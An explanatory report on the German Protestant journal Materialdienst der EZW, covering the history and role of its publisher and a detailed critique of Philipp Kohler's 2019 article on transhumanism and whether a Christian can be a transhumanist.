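# Materialdienst der EZW: a German Protestant journal on transhumanism and belief in AI

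## What is the Materialdienst der EZW, and for whom does it speak?

The *Materialdienst der EZW* is a German-language journal about religions and worldviews. Its publisher is the Evangelische Zentralstelle für Weltanschauungsfragen (EZW, roughly "Protestant Central Office for Questions of Worldview"), a research and advice office in Berlin. The office belongs to the Evangelische Kirche in Deutschland (EKD), the body that joins Germany's regional Protestant churches. In 2021 the journal took a new main title, *Zeitschrift für Religion und Weltanschauung* (ZRW, "Journal for Religion and Worldview"), and kept the old one as a subtitle.

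A worldview (in German, *Weltanschauung*) is a set of convictions, religious or secular, that explains human beings and the world and guides conduct. Islam and atheist humanism are both worldviews in this sense. Because the term is so broad, a church journal came to cover transhumanism, the view that human beings can and should use science and technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Transhumanists discuss much longer lives, genetic modification and the transfer of a mind to a computer. The journal's main article on the subject, by Philipp Kohler, led the September 2019 issue of the EZW's *Materialdienst*.

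### Why German Protestantism has a worldview office

The office grew out of a crisis for the German churches. In *Apologetische Zentrale?*, an essay on the office's task, Martin Fritz (2021), one of its theologians, describes how the churches lost their monopoly. The Weimar constitution of 1919 separated church and state, and leaving the church became socially acceptable. Freethinkers' associations and the socialist and communist parties campaigned for people to leave. At the same time, Germans were joining Methodists, Pentecostals, anthroposophists, spiritualists and adherents of *völkisch* (ethnic-nationalist) religion in unprecedented numbers.

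Protestant organisers concluded that, besides evangelism and poor relief, the church had to answer the intellectual case against it. This work is called apologetics, from the Greek *apología*, a speech in one's own defence. In a history published by the EZW (2000), Matthias Pöhlmann defines it as giving a public account of Christian faith in encounter and argument with other worldviews and religious movements.

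Alexander Benatar, a researcher at the office, reconstructed its origins from church archives for the centenary issue of the EZW's *Zeitschrift für Religion und Weltanschauung* (2021). The Central-Ausschuss für die Innere Mission, a Protestant committee for home mission and social work dating from 1848/49, was chiefly responsible for founding it. In 1921 the committee told the church authorities in Berlin that apologetic work had to expand to resist both "Catholic propaganda" and un-Christian views of life. That September it created a post for a full-time apologist, and Carl Gunther Schweitzer took up the job on 1 January 1922. This was the Apologetische Centrale, the EZW's predecessor.

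The Centrale trained clergy and lay people, published, and built an archive on hundreds of groups. It had six staff by 1926 and later sixteen, all of whom lost their jobs in 1931 after an insolvency scandal at the parent committee. Its record under Nazism is mixed. Walter Künneth, Schweitzer's successor, at first hoped for a national renewal and gave the Gestapo material on the political attitudes of religious groups. He then turned against the regime's ideology and wrote a well-known reply to the racial theorist Alfred Rosenberg. The Reich Ministry for Church Affairs had the Centrale shut on 10 December 1937.

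### The new office of 1960 and its limits

Around the turn of 2021, the EZW marked sixty years since its own founding in 1960 and a hundred since that of the Centrale. The theological library index IxTheo's *Evangelische Zentralstelle für Weltanschauungsfragen* also dates the office from 1960 and lists the Centrale as its forerunner. The refoundation took more than a year of quarrelling. In November 1958 Otto Dibelius, who chaired the EKD's Council, proposed a new office that would, among other things, correct the record when someone attacked the church. He had a personal reason, since East German propaganda was vilifying him as the "atomic bishop" over the West German debate on nuclear weapons. The Protestant welfare organisation, heir to the old Central-Ausschuss, wanted an office for practical church work and resented the Council for taking it over.

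They settled in February 1960, and the task of rebutting attacks disappeared from the plan. The EKD became the legal owner of the office, while a governing board took charge of its work. Under the provisional statute of July 1960, the EKD's Council appointed five of the board's members and the welfare organisation appointed two. The planners also kept the word "apologetics" out of the name because they thought it had too many negative associations for younger people. Kurt Hutten, chief editor of the *Materialdienst* since 1933 and the author of a standard work on sects, opened the new office in Stuttgart on 1 April 1960. The EKD's Council decided in 1995 to move it to Berlin, where it has been since 1997.

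The planners agreed that the office should have no *kirchenamtlicher Charakter*, meaning that it should not act as an organ of church administration. At a board meeting in January 1961, the EKD's own representative insisted that the office had to work independently, but the board also heard that it should publish as little as possible that might harm the churches in the East. Two months later Hutten's first theological colleague, Siegfried von Kortzfleisch, proposed going to a Christian peace conference in Prague, and the president of the EKD's administration ruled the trip out. Benatar concludes in the EZW history that the office's independence was subject to church politics from the start. He was on the payroll when he wrote this, but his account is unflattering and rests on minutes and letters. It concerns a Cold War quarrel and gives no sign that anyone in the EKD has steered what the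 journal prints about technology.

The church also funds the office. In 1959 the EKD's Council set aside 20,000 marks for the new office and accepted financial responsibility for it. Some research money now comes from outside the church. The German Research Foundation's entry on the office, DFG's *Evangelische Zentralstelle für Weltanschauungsfragen (EZW)*, lists grants that include REDiCON, a project on religion, digitality and confessional identity in which Fritz is an applicant. Church funds are shrinking, and Fritz ends the 2021 essay by leaving open how far the church will keep paying for such specialists.

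### What the office does

Under its 1996 statute, the EZW is the EKD's central scholarly office for study, documentation, information and advice on present-day religious and ideological currents. It must follow developments and work out what they mean for the church. It must also help present the Christian understanding of God and the world alongside other understandings, and the statute's term for this is Protestant apologetics.

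In practice, much of the work is answering questions from journalists, state agencies, parishes and private people, some of them in a family crisis over a relative who has joined a group. Fritz adds a task that the statute does not mention, which is meeting the groups the staff write about for dialogue. This dialogue began as a way to get the facts right and has become an aim in itself, since the office now accepts religious plurality as permanent. Some statements from the old Centrale suggest that its people still hoped to reverse this plurality.

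These tasks can get in each other's way, and the result depends heavily on how an author does apologetics. Fritz distinguishes two types. Confrontational apologetics measures every other position against the church's own creed. This persuades only people who already accept the creed, and any movement outside Christianity is bound to be judged too far from orthodoxy, so a confrontational article on transhumanism would hardly be worth reading for its conclusion. Mediating apologetics tries to show that Christianity is defensible in light of what people now hold to be true. It takes the other side's questions seriously, even where the apologist may have to restate Christian belief as a result, so a mediating article could in principle reach any conclusion. Fritz thinks this approach makes apologetics considerably more capable of dialogue.

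Fritz thinks apologists should state their own position openly and that they need criteria for judging religions. Fritz suggests four criteria in the closing pages of the essay, in the EZW centenary number. People must be free to accept or reject a religion. The religion must stay in conversation with critical reason and help the person to flourish, and it should keep to a middle course between fundamentalist hardening and secularist dissolution. Kai Funkschmidt, then the journal's responsible editor, described the house attitude as "not neutral, but fair" in the first 2021 number of the EZW's *Zeitschrift für Religion und Weltanschauung*.

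### From mimeographed sheets to the ZRW

The journal is older than the EZW. The Protestant press association of Württemberg, in south-western Germany, published the first *Materialdienst* in 1928. It had about ten mimeographed pages and came out every two or three weeks. The title means something like "information service". In an editorial for the EZW, Funkschmidt defends the dull title as a sign of sobriety, since the press tended to sensationalise "sects". The editors nevertheless wanted a title that described the contents for the centenary year, and the first issue of 2021 appeared as the ZRW.

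In 2019 the journal came out monthly and cost €36 a year; in 2021 it came out every two months and cost €39. EZW's guide for contributors, *Styleguide/Merkblatt für Autorinnen und Autoren* (2025), also gives six issues a year. It lists as editor Rüdiger Braun, who in 2021 was the office's specialist for Islam and other non-Christian religions. The academic publisher Nomos has handled printing and distribution since volume 86. The guide lists the intended readers as theologians and scholars of religion, as well as parish offices, Catholic dioceses, schools and school authorities. Authors have to write so that non-academics can follow.

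The September 2019 issue, number 9 of volume 82, shows how the editors fill the format.

| Section | September 2019 | Length under the 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Lead article (*Im Blickpunkt*) | Transhumanism | 10–15 pages |
| Reports (*Berichte*) | Church guidance papers on resisting populism | section no longer listed |
| Documentation (*Dokumentation*) | Lama Ole Nydahl and the Diamond Way, a Buddhist movement, part two | 3–8 pages |
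| Short news (*Informationen*) | A Muslim umbrella body; a split among secular humanists; yoga in parish halls; a victims' initiative concerning Jehovah's Witnesses | 1–5 pages |
| Keyword (*Stichwort*) | Veganism | none given |
| Book reviews (*Bücher*) | A Christian–Muslim marriage; the psychology of false memory | up to 3 pages |

The office does not necessarily disapprove of the subjects on this list, which include both transhumanism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Hansjörg Hemminger warmly reviews the book about the Christian–Muslim couple and hopes it finds many readers. The report on populism concerns what churches themselves had published. Funkschmidt reviews a popular book on memory research and explains that it matters to advisers on worldviews because they rely on the accounts of people who have left a group, and sincere memories can be false. The journal seems to cover subjects because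 they shape how people live, or because a pastor or adviser is likely to encounter them.

So the office sorts its material by conviction, whether or not something counts as a religion. Veganism gets a keyword entry just as a church or a sect would. Transhumanism fits this scheme without having to be called a faith, though it sits near the edge of the field. The EZW's 2025 guide lists five subject desks, none with technology in its title. The nearest is the desk for fundamental questions and "currents of the secular and religious spirit of the age", which Fritz held in 2021. Kohler writes in the article that churches were mentioning transhumanism more often but still seldom addressed it directly.

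### Whose opinion is a signed article?

Formally, authors are responsible for the content of their own articles, which do not necessarily give the publisher's opinion, according to the imprint on the last page of the September 2019 issue. The 2021 imprint has the same wording. Such disclaimers are common in periodicals, but this one means more because some contributors, including Kohler, were not on the EZW's staff. The list of authors includes his master's degree in general rhetoric and his post as officer for worldview questions in the regional church of Württemberg. Four of the seven people on that list worked for the EZW. The other three were Kohler, Hemminger (who had earlier held a similar post in the same regional church) and Bee Scherer, a professor of religious studies in Canterbury.

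Kohler was therefore a colleague from the same profession, employed by a different church body. The article has the authority of a specialist whom the editors trusted with their lead slot and cover. They evidently thought the subject important and the treatment sound enough to print. This does not show that they agreed with the article, much less that the church in Württemberg did.

Some EZW publications come closer to expressing the office's own view. The EZW writes the keyword entries itself, for its own lexicon of religion and worldviews, so the September 2019 entry on veganism is better evidence of its view of veganism than Kohler's essay is of its view of transhumanism. The EZW also publishes a series of booklets, the *EZW-Texte*. Staff members wrote the two advertised in the September 2019 issue, one on religious policy and one on Islamic associations. But these too appear under their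 authors' names, and the series also includes work by outside editors, such as a 2021 volume on religious education in Hamburg.

An official position of the EKD would have to come from the church's governing bodies, such as the Council, which set up the EZW, or the synod, the church parliament that approved a treaty on military chaplaincy in 1957. An article does not become an official position because an EKD institution printed it. Even a decision of the EKD has limited reach, since its member churches, as Benatar notes in the EZW history, remained independent regional churches and did not have to follow its instructions.

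## What does the journal say transhumanism is?

Michael Utsch, a psychologist on the EZW's staff, published the five-page article *Transhumanismus* in the journal in 2017. Kohler's *Der Transhumanismus* followed in 2019. Its footnotes give examples of church writing on the subject but don't mention Utsch, so there is no sign that Kohler was building on an earlier house view. He proposes his own theory, that no single transhumanism exists. In his account, many transhumanisms share one idea with very little content, and each fills it out with the convictions of a larger worldview.

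Kohler starts with transhumanists themselves, who have no binding canon. Julian Huxley, the biologist who took up the word in the 1950s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are central authors, but their writings don't have the standing that the Bible has for Christians. The associations are mostly discussion platforms or research networks, and much of the community meets informally or argues in Facebook and Reddit groups. Kohler suspects that most transhumanists are "silent", meaning that they agree with the idea, perhaps unknowingly, but do nothing to shape or spread it. This definition is so broad that it could include people who have never heard of transhumanism, and nobody can even roughly estimate how many people fit it.

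Kohler gives membership figures for Humanity+, probably the largest transhumanist network. It grew from about 3,000 members in 2005, when it was called the World Transhumanist Association, to just under 20,000 in 2019. The 2005 figure comes from the association's survey reports and the 2019 figure from private correspondence. Both appear in a footnote on Zoltan Istvan, an American transhumanist writer who had claimed that the number of transhumanists had tripled within a few years. Kohler advises readers to take such claims first of all as bids for attention, because concrete figures usually cover only one group or current.

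### One idea with three parts

According to Kohler, all transhumanisms share three convictions and nothing more.

1. Human nature is unfinished, because evolution has not completed it, and it has enormous potential.
2. People can develop this potential and, in many cases, must. This often becomes a moral imperative to keep optimising oneself.
3. Development can succeed only with the help of science and technology, though other things may contribute. It leads towards a posthuman, a being so far beyond present humans that it no longer counts as one.

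A transhuman is someone on the way to becoming posthuman. Kohler adds that quite a few transhumanists reject the word "posthuman" because they care about the process and have no end point in mind.

None of the three convictions has a fixed meaning. Transhumanists can disagree about whether they want to improve human beings, merely change them or make them perfect, and about which technologies are acceptable. Who counts as transhuman is also unsettled. Kohler asks whether a tattoo or a course of medicine is enough, or whether a person must have modified 50.1% of the body. He thinks people can still decide where to draw a line, but their decision will change with context.

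Kohler notes that the proposal resembles what the political theorist Michael Freeden calls a thin ideology, a small set of political claims that people combine with a fuller ideology. Scholars of populism often use the concept. Kohler declines to use the term because a concept from political science would not capture religious and spiritual transhumanisms.

### Kurzweil and Istvan

Kohler complains that many analysts describe one form of transhumanism thoroughly and mistake it for transhumanism as a whole. His first example is Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google. In 2013 Kurzweil told a congress called Global Futures 2045 that mind uploading, the transfer of a person's consciousness to a computer, would be possible by 2045. He also predicted that machines would replace biological bodies by the end of the century, resulting in digital immortality. Kurzweil calls this turning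 point the "singularity", and those who expect it are called Singularitarians.

Kohler argues that supporting Kurzweil's programme is sufficient to make someone a transhumanist but not necessary, and gives four reasons why a transhumanist need not want uploading. Many transhumanists do not seek immortality and hope at most for a longer life, usually just for more years in good health. Those who do want immortality see other routes to it, such as molecular nanotechnology, synthetic organs or genetic modification. A long and healthy life would in any case be only a fraction of the human potential that transhumanists want to develop. Some transhumanists reject the whole vision, including certain self-described cyborgs who want to change the human being but see no point in living longer.

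The second example is Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016 as the Transhumanist Party's candidate. According to Kohler, Istvan claims that a person is a transhumanist if and only if they are an atheist or indifferent to religion and also want "to raise the world to new heights using science, technology, and reason". Kohler replies that atheism is neither sufficient, since many atheists are not transhumanists, nor necessary, since many transhumanists are not atheists.

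Only the point about necessity counts against Istvan's definition. The definition has two conditions, so an atheist with no interest in technology is not a counterexample. The point about sufficiency does count against a stronger claim. According to The New Atlantis, an American magazine, Istvan argued in a *Huffington Post* article that atheism necessarily entails transhumanism, whether atheists know it or not. Kohler also accuses Istvan of tacking atheism onto a shortened statement of the transhumanist idea, and Istvan's own words support this. In the passage excerpted in The Dish's *Should Atheists Be Transhumanists?* (2013), Istvan describes the "core" of transhumanist thought as discontent with frail, mortal bodies, followed by a vision of transforming them through science, without mentioning God.

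The counterexamples are religious transhumanists. The Mormon Transhumanist Association dates from 3 March 2006 and the Christian Transhumanist Association from 7 July 2013, and Kohler mentions attempts to connect transhumanism with Buddhism, Judaism and Islam. He notes that Istvan has admitted elsewhere that not all transhumanists are atheists, citing a talk on transhumanism, religion and atheism. The Mormon association hosts the video, dated May 2014. According to the summary on its page *Zoltan Istvan*, Istvan makes the milder claim that a godless outlook "naturally aligns" with transhumanist ideals.

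Kohler grants that most active transhumanists are atheists, naturalists or indifferent to religion. He bases this on the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of its own members, which provide little evidence about the silent majority he believes exists.

### What the host worldview does

Kohler agrees with Istvan on one point, that a transhumanist needs some worldview. The three convictions don't explain human beings or the world, and they give no comprehensive answers about society, politics, the church or science. The idea therefore has to attach to a set of beliefs that people already hold. Kohler calls this set the *weltanschaulicher Wirt*, or host worldview, using the biological word for an organism on which another one lives. Kohler quotes an earlier use of the metaphor by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who wrote in 1994 that transhumanism has no fixed political niche and that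 its "hosts", by which he meant people rather than belief systems, link it to the views they already had.

The host supplies the interpretation that the idea lacks, and the result is a specific form such as libertarian transhumanism, democratic transhumanism or Extropianism (the philosopher Max More's doctrine of perpetual progress). Any compatible host will do, and Kohler tests compatibility with three questions drawn from the three convictions. Do its adherents think human beings are unfinished and able to develop? Do they consider this development morally required? Do they believe people may and should use science and technology for it?

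Each form of transhumanism then takes on the character of the worldview it is combined with. Istvan combines the basic idea with militant atheism, and his version is exclusive and strongly ideological. Many members of Humanity+ are more relaxed atheists, so religious interpretations can exist there alongside secular ones. This also explains why transhumanists disagree with each other. Huxley's version conflicts with a Christian one because he understood human nature in purely naturalistic terms, although both versions are compatible with the basic idea. Kohler applies the same reasoning to a disagreement between two German scholars, Reinhard Heil and Andreas Woyke, over whether transhumanism is an ideology or a pseudo-religious ideology. He thinks each described a real form of transhumanism and mistook it for the whole.

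For critics, this means spending less time on gadgets and more on the view of human beings behind them. Anna Puzio made a similar complaint three years later in *Über-Menschen* (2022), a philosophical dissertation on transhumanism. Puzio writes that research had concentrated on technological visions, and instead examines what six transhumanists say and argue about being human.

### Loh's rival classification

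Janina Loh, a philosopher of technology then at the University of Vienna, would not count Kurzweil as a transhumanist. Loh's workshop handout *Trans- und Posthumanismus* (2018) divides the field into three currents. The third, critical posthumanism, has little to do with building anything and includes feminist philosophers such as Rosi Braidotti.

| | Transhumanism | Technological posthumanism | Critical posthumanism |
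|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Improve human beings through technology | Create something that supersedes them | Criticise the inherited concept of the human |
| Role of technology | Means | Mainly an end in itself | A category to question |
| The posthuman | An upgraded human, "human x.0" | Chiefly an artificial superintelligence | A new understanding of the human |
| Example | Bostrom, More | Kurzweil | Braidotti |

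Kohler knows this scheme from Loh's introductory book and replies in a footnote that Kurzweil professes to be a transhumanist, and that even if he were not one, a life extensionist or a cyborg could take his place in the argument. This is enough to show that no single form exhausts the idea of transhumanism, but not that Kurzweil's form realises that idea, which is about developing human potential. According to Loh, technological posthumanists treat the improvement of humans as a pleasant side effect on the way to a machine "superspecies". Whether Kurzweil's form realises the idea depends largely on whether an uploaded mind would still be the person. If it would, uploading is an extreme case of human development; otherwise it is a kind of replacement. The three convictions leave this open, so on Kohler's theory the answer would have to come from the host.

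Loh's boundary between transhumanism and technological posthumanism is also unclear. In *Feministische Ansätze im Trans- und Posthumanismus* (2019), an article for the University of Bern's magazine *genderstudies*, Loh reports that some transhumanists, including More, count technological posthumanism as part of their own movement. Loh also grants that technological posthumanism contains every element of transhumanism. The handout puts mind uploading under technological posthumanism, but Loh's newspaper essay *Die Propheten der Übersteigerung* (2018) lists it among the techniques that matter to transhumanists.

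The two schemes can be used together, since Loh sorts by goal and Kohler by worldview. Loh's has the clear advantage of separating wanting better humans from wanting a successor to humans. These aims are very different, which people can easily overlook when they speak of a single transhumanist idea.

### How thin is the idea?

Kohler's claim that the choice of host is arbitrary is harder to defend. In the newspaper essay, Loh places transhumanism close to John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism and Darwin's theory of evolution, and traces several of its ideas to humanism. Loh also finds that most transhumanists think mainly about individuals and take little interest in the political consequences. Katia Schwerzmann (2020), reviewing Loh's book, argues that transhumanists reinforce a liberal-capitalist ideology of productivity, growth and control over nature, whether or not they spell out any politics.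 Schwerzmann adds that they treat more life as good in itself, regardless of how a person lives it. If Schwerzmann is right, transhumanism has a good deal of content before it attaches to any host.

Kohler could answer as he answered Heil and Woyke, by saying that Schwerzmann mistakes the dominant form of transhumanism for the idea itself. But he could answer any critic this way, because he can assign whatever they find in transhumanists to the host. The existence of Mormon and Christian transhumanist associations is enough to refute Istvan, but not Schwerzmann. To settle the matter, someone would have to check whether these transhumanists also regard more life and more capacity as good in themselves. Kohler gives the associations' founding dates and cites an article on Mormon transhumanism, but he does not describe what the members teach.

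The second conviction includes a duty. Loh also finds a call to take an active part in humanity's technological evolution, which supports Kohler, but Kohler had read Loh's book, so the agreement is not independent. Other summaries contain no such duty. Georg Gasser, in *Überwindung des Menschen?!*, an essay on transhumanism and the Christian view of human beings, quotes the 2009 Transhumanist Declaration, in which transhumanists "envision the possibility" of overcoming ageing, cognitive deficits and involuntary suffering. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, whom Loh lists as a representative of transhumanism, wrote in a text for the Katholische Akademie in Bayern (2023) that transhumanists see technical innovation as the decisive aid to a better quality of life.

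A duty to transform humanity is a substantial moral claim, so including it means that transhumanism is no longer a thin idea and excludes anyone who merely defends the right to modify one's own body. Without that duty, the idea is thin enough to fit almost any host worldview, but little separates a transhumanist from someone who approves of vaccines and glasses. Kohler's wording suggests a way out, since he writes that potential must be developed "in many cases" and that an imperative "often" arises. He also allows a weak reading on which improvement is an option open to discussion, and his case for a Christian transhumanism depends on it. The strength of the "ought" would then depend on the host worldview, and transhumanists would share only the conviction that human potential is worth developing.

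## Can a Christian be a transhumanist, on the journal's account?

Kohler thinks a Christian can be a transhumanist, within limits, and can agree with all three convictions of the transhumanist idea. Improving human beings seems to him a genuinely Christian idea, as does the belief that God has put people in charge of creation and that they may use science and technology to shape it. But he doubts that Christianity fits most existing forms of transhumanism, because they are usually part of secular, atheist or naturalist worldviews.

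In a footnote to the EZW article, Kohler says that by "Christian" he means the position described in the *Handbuch Weltanschauungen*, a German reference work on worldviews. He concedes that some other interpretations of Christianity come very close to transhumanism or even coincide with it, so his answer applies to something like mainstream church teaching rather than all of Christianity.

### Four matters to discuss first

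Kohler thinks anyone who wanted to combine Christianity and transhumanism would have to discuss at least four matters, the first of which is human incompleteness. He holds that human life is fragmentary, and that this is part of a person's identity rather than a defect or sinful flaw to be repaired. It points ahead to a completion that God will bring about at the end of time. Kohler also appeals to the incarnation, the belief that God became human in Christ. He argues that if God took on a weak human life, weakness cannot count against being the image of God. He quotes the theologian Henning Luther, who called weakness and imperfection the "essential core" of that image.

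Kohler also argues that Christians strive for perfection because God has already recognised them, not to win recognition. His reasoning resembles the Protestant doctrine of justification, though he does not name it. According to that doctrine, God accepts people before they have achieved anything.

No invention could refute Kohler's claim, because it is about what weakness is worth, and curing a weakness does not show that it was worthless. But the claim is a poor guide to particular cases. Kohler calls optimisation sensible, so he cannot want to keep every weakness, and he gives no rule for telling the incompleteness that belongs to a person from an illness that doctors should treat. Perhaps he means only that people will remain incomplete however much they improve, in which case he has no objection to any single improvement.

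Kohler also rejects, on grounds of justice, technologies and agendas that widen the gap between rich and poor or between the powerful and the powerless. Progress should above all strengthen the weak and bring back those society has left behind. He therefore wants everyone to have access, secured by law for example, and nobody to need the technology to take part in society. People who refuse or fear it also belong to the community of God and his creatures. He considers optimisation "not a must", only an option that makes sense in some situations.

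Technical progress could widen access by making enhancements cheaper, but it could also make refusal harder. Suppose a drug for better concentration cost a few cents a dose. Everyone could afford it, and within a few years employers and examiners might expect people to take it. Kohler's two demands would then conflict, and only law and custom could keep the drug optional.

The third point is the uncertainty of forecasts. Transhumanists mostly describe possibilities, and Kohler holds that nobody can remove the uncertainty from a vision of the future, however realistic it looks. He takes this from Johannes Gabriel, the author of a book on how scholars deal with the future, who describes the future as always containing more possibilities than people can expect. Kohler adds that people can still act without certainty about the future, provided they are pragmatic and self-critical. This point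 is less theological than the others, but earlier in the article he suggests that faith may even require people to shape the present with the means they have instead of speculating. He then asks whether those means don't include much of what transhumanists are working on.

Technical progress can weaken this objection more than any other. Once a device works, nobody has to forecast it, so engineers can remove the objection case by case, although people will keep making new forecasts.

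Finally, Kohler insists that God, as lord of creation, has the last word over life and death. Even if future technology overcame biological death, he argues, people still could not escape death, mainly because the final decision lies with God. A footnote adds that digital immortality could last only as long as this universe. He also says human improvement will probably always remain *Stückwerk* (piecework), the word Luther's Bible uses where Paul writes that we know only in part.

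Technical progress would not refute this point, because Kohler already grants everything that engineers could deliver. Still, it poses little problem for a transhumanist who would be content with a million healthy years. Kohler limits what Christians may hope for from technology but gives no reason here to refuse a longer life.

### Strong and weak readings

Kohler thinks these points rule out a strong reading of the transhumanist idea. On that reading, people have an absolute duty to keep optimising themselves, human nature can become perfect or even an object of worship, and people place hopes of salvation in speculative technologies. He believes people who think this way lose sight of others and of God, and also of themselves, because anyone who looks only to the person they may become soon forgets who they are now.

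Kohler has few objections to a weak reading of transhumanism. In his view, a Christian can believe that human beings are able to change within limits, treat such change as an option to discuss, and argue for a sensible and realistic use of technology. He then asks how this differs from Christianity as it already exists. He suggests that the difference may lie in a more radical but not absolute demand, a passionate plea to use modern technology to improve human nature and to take an active part in promoting and shaping it.

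This is a slight difference of emphasis. Churches have run hospitals for centuries, and this is not considered transhumanist. A distinction from the American theologian Ron Cole-Turner would make Kohler's answer more precise. *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation* (Redding and Cole-Turner, 2017), the notes to a podcast episode, compares redemption to therapy, because both restore a normal or original state, and glorification to enhancement, because both go far beyond it. A weak Christian transhumanist could then be a Christian who advocates enhancement as strongly as other Christians advocate therapy. According to the notes, the distinction cannot settle the moral questions, so it would identify these Christians without showing that they are right.

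### What happens to the duty?

Kohler's argument contains a tension. His second conviction includes a duty to develop human potential, which a compatible worldview has to accept. On the weak reading, Christians do not accept this duty, so by his own test the Christians he approves of are not transhumanists. Those who pass the test risk holding the strong reading, which he rejects. At the end, he brings back a demand so that he can distinguish weak transhumanists from other Christians.

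The best reply open to Kohler is that a duty need not be absolute. He says that "an absolute moral imperative to constant optimisation" has no place in Christianity, but most duties are weaker than that. People ought to keep their promises, for example, but not when a life is at stake. A weaker duty to optimise would fit the hedged wording of the second conviction. Kohler also calls transhumanism a "fuzzy concept", one that applies by degrees and according to context, so someone who accepts a modest duty could be a transhumanist to a modest degree.

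The reply is stronger if the duty falls on societies. A society might be obliged to develop improvements and offer them to everyone, while each person remained free to decline. This would fit both of Kohler's demands about justice and his closing plea to promote and shape technology. But he does not say this, and it conflicts with his statement that the weak view does not morally command the change. He would have to restrict that statement to individuals.

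### Between Cole-Turner and Dürr

Two theologians writing outside the EZW take positions on either side of Kohler's. Cole-Turner, a professor at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, is the more sympathetic to transhumanism. In *Going beyond the Human*, Cole-Turner (2015) argues that transhumanism is a Christian concept, which today's transhumanists have secularised by adding evolution and technological progress to the Christian promise of *theosis*.

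*Theosis*, or divinisation, is the teaching that God will transform human beings until they share in the divine nature. *Technology and Eschatology* traces it to the second-century theologian Irenaeus of Lyon, who thought that humanity began immature and that God completes it in Christ. People become godlike but remain creatures. Eastern theologians kept this teaching at the centre, while western ones have mostly understood salvation as forgiveness and moral renewal. Cole-Turner proposes going back to Eastern Orthodoxy to find the idea of human perfection in Christianity, but Kohler remarks that this is unnecessary.

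Kohler quotes Cole-Turner's claim that Christianity is transhumanism in its most original, profound and radical form, but doubts it. Their views are still closer than this disagreement suggests. In *Christian Transhumanism* (2017), Cole-Turner argues that the Christian version of transhumanism is the more profound because it renounces self-enhancement in order to serve God's purposes. Kohler likewise denies that people can raise themselves to God.

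The remaining dispute is partly about the word "transhumanist", and Kohler has the stronger argument. On his definition, transhumanists need science and technology, but if God does the transforming, technology is at most an aid. The only such aid Kohler cites from Cole-Turner's thought is psychedelic drugs, which might dissolve the old self and make room for a new one.

Oliver Dürr, a Swiss theologian, is more critical than Kohler. His book *Homo Novus* (2021) presents Christianity and transhumanism as rivals, and one part is subtitled "Christian faith or transhumanism?" In Dürr's account, transhumanists promise that humanity will redeem itself through science, medicine and technology. His alternative is *Vollendlichkeit*, a word he coined from the German words for completion and finitude. Frederike van Oorschot explains the contrast in an overview of the German debate for the religious education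 magazine *Loccumer Pelikan* (2025). Transhumanists want to extend finite life until it becomes infinite, whereas Christians expect God to bring finite life to completion. Kohler makes a similar point about death.

Kohler could object that Dürr mistakes one form of transhumanism for the whole. The objection has some force, since Dürr deliberately uses the word to include the technological posthumanism that Loh keeps separate. But Dürr also argues that technology changes how people see the world before they adopt any theory about it, and the objection does not answer that argument. The book opens with E. T. A. Hoffmann's 1816 story *The Sandman*, in which a student looks through a spyglass at Olimpia, an automaton, and falls in love with her. At the end he looks through the same glass at his fiancée, Clara, and takes her for a wooden doll.

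Kohler holds that people adopt and interpret technologies through their worldview. If Dürr is right, the technologies also change that worldview, and Christians who adopt them on the weak reading may not keep to that reading for long. A short story cannot show that this happens. Dürr has better support in what the critic Evgeny Morozov calls technological solutionism, the habit of treating every social problem as having a technical fix. People with this habit will find it hard to see human incompleteness as anything but a defect. Dürr mostly criticizes how transhumanists interpret technology and what they plan to do with it, and does not reject technology as such.

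### The pressure to optimise

A more recent German paper, also from outside the EZW, takes up this worry about pressure. In *Transhumanismus und Künstliche Intelligenz*, Max Tretter, a researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, says that transhumanism consists of a diagnosis that human beings are deficient and an imperative to optimise them. Kohler's weak Christian transhumanist accepts neither and so would not count as a transhumanist by this definition. Yet Tretter also thinks that some forms of transhumanism are legitimate, provided they respect human vulnerability and create no additional pressure or injustice. It is hard to see how an imperative to optimise could meet the condition about pressure. Tretter thus runs into the same difficulty as Kohler, probably because writers on this subject need an imperative to make transhumanism distinctive but have to soften it to allow an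 acceptable version.

Tretter is mainly concerned with pressure to improve oneself that exists even when nobody advocates it. Drawing on Ahmad Milad Karimi's book *Gott 2.0*, Tretter argues that ideals of optimisation are already common in society, and that AI systems pick them up from training data and amplify them. The claim about AI is a conjecture, because the paper reports no test of any system's output. The claim about society has better support, since Tretter can point to people who already inject themselves with experimental peptides. If such pressure is widespread, it does not help much to call improvement optional, as Kohler does. Kohler's demand that nobody should need the technology to take part in society is more useful, because it applies even where no one claims a duty to improve.

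Tretter also rejects the proposal to build a Christian view of human beings into AI systems. Christians disagree about what that view is, as their conflicts over abortion and homosexuality show, and choosing one version would fit poorly with the Protestant respect for individual judgement. Kohler faces a milder form of this problem because he relies on one reference work to define the Christian position.

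In an overview for RPI Loccum, van Oorschot complains instead that the theological debate about AI and transhumanism has little technical content. According to the overview, theologians treat both as cultural phenomena, seldom discuss particular applications, and use them to reflect on their own view of humanity. Van Oorschot quotes the theologian Peter Dabrock, who thinks there are "simply other pressing problems" and that debates about transhumanism can easily distract from them. The overview reworks an article that van Oorschot (2023) had published in an academic journal, so it mostly covers work from before that year.

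Kohler shares some of this impatience, since he too wants less speculation and more attention to the present. But he does not apply his four points to any available technology. In his article, a Christian wondering whether to take a drug for better concentration will find good questions about motive and about colleagues who cannot afford the drug or do not want it, but will have to work out the answer alone.

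## What does it say about AI religions, Silicon Valley, longtermism and AI risk?

Kohler's article is also the best evidence of how the journal treats AI religions and predictions of human extinction, although he covers both in a few sentences and footnotes. Other authors have written for the EZW about digital technology more generally. The theologian Werner Thiede wrote the lead article of the journal's May 2015 issue, on the "acceleration society", arguing, according to its subtitle, that the pace set by digital technology favours posthumanism. In 2019 the EZW published the book *Die digitale Revolution und ihre Kinder* ("The Digital Revolution and Its Children"). Pirker (2019) contributed *Digitalität wirkt Wandel*, eighteen pages on the anthropological, theological and ethical sides of digital change.

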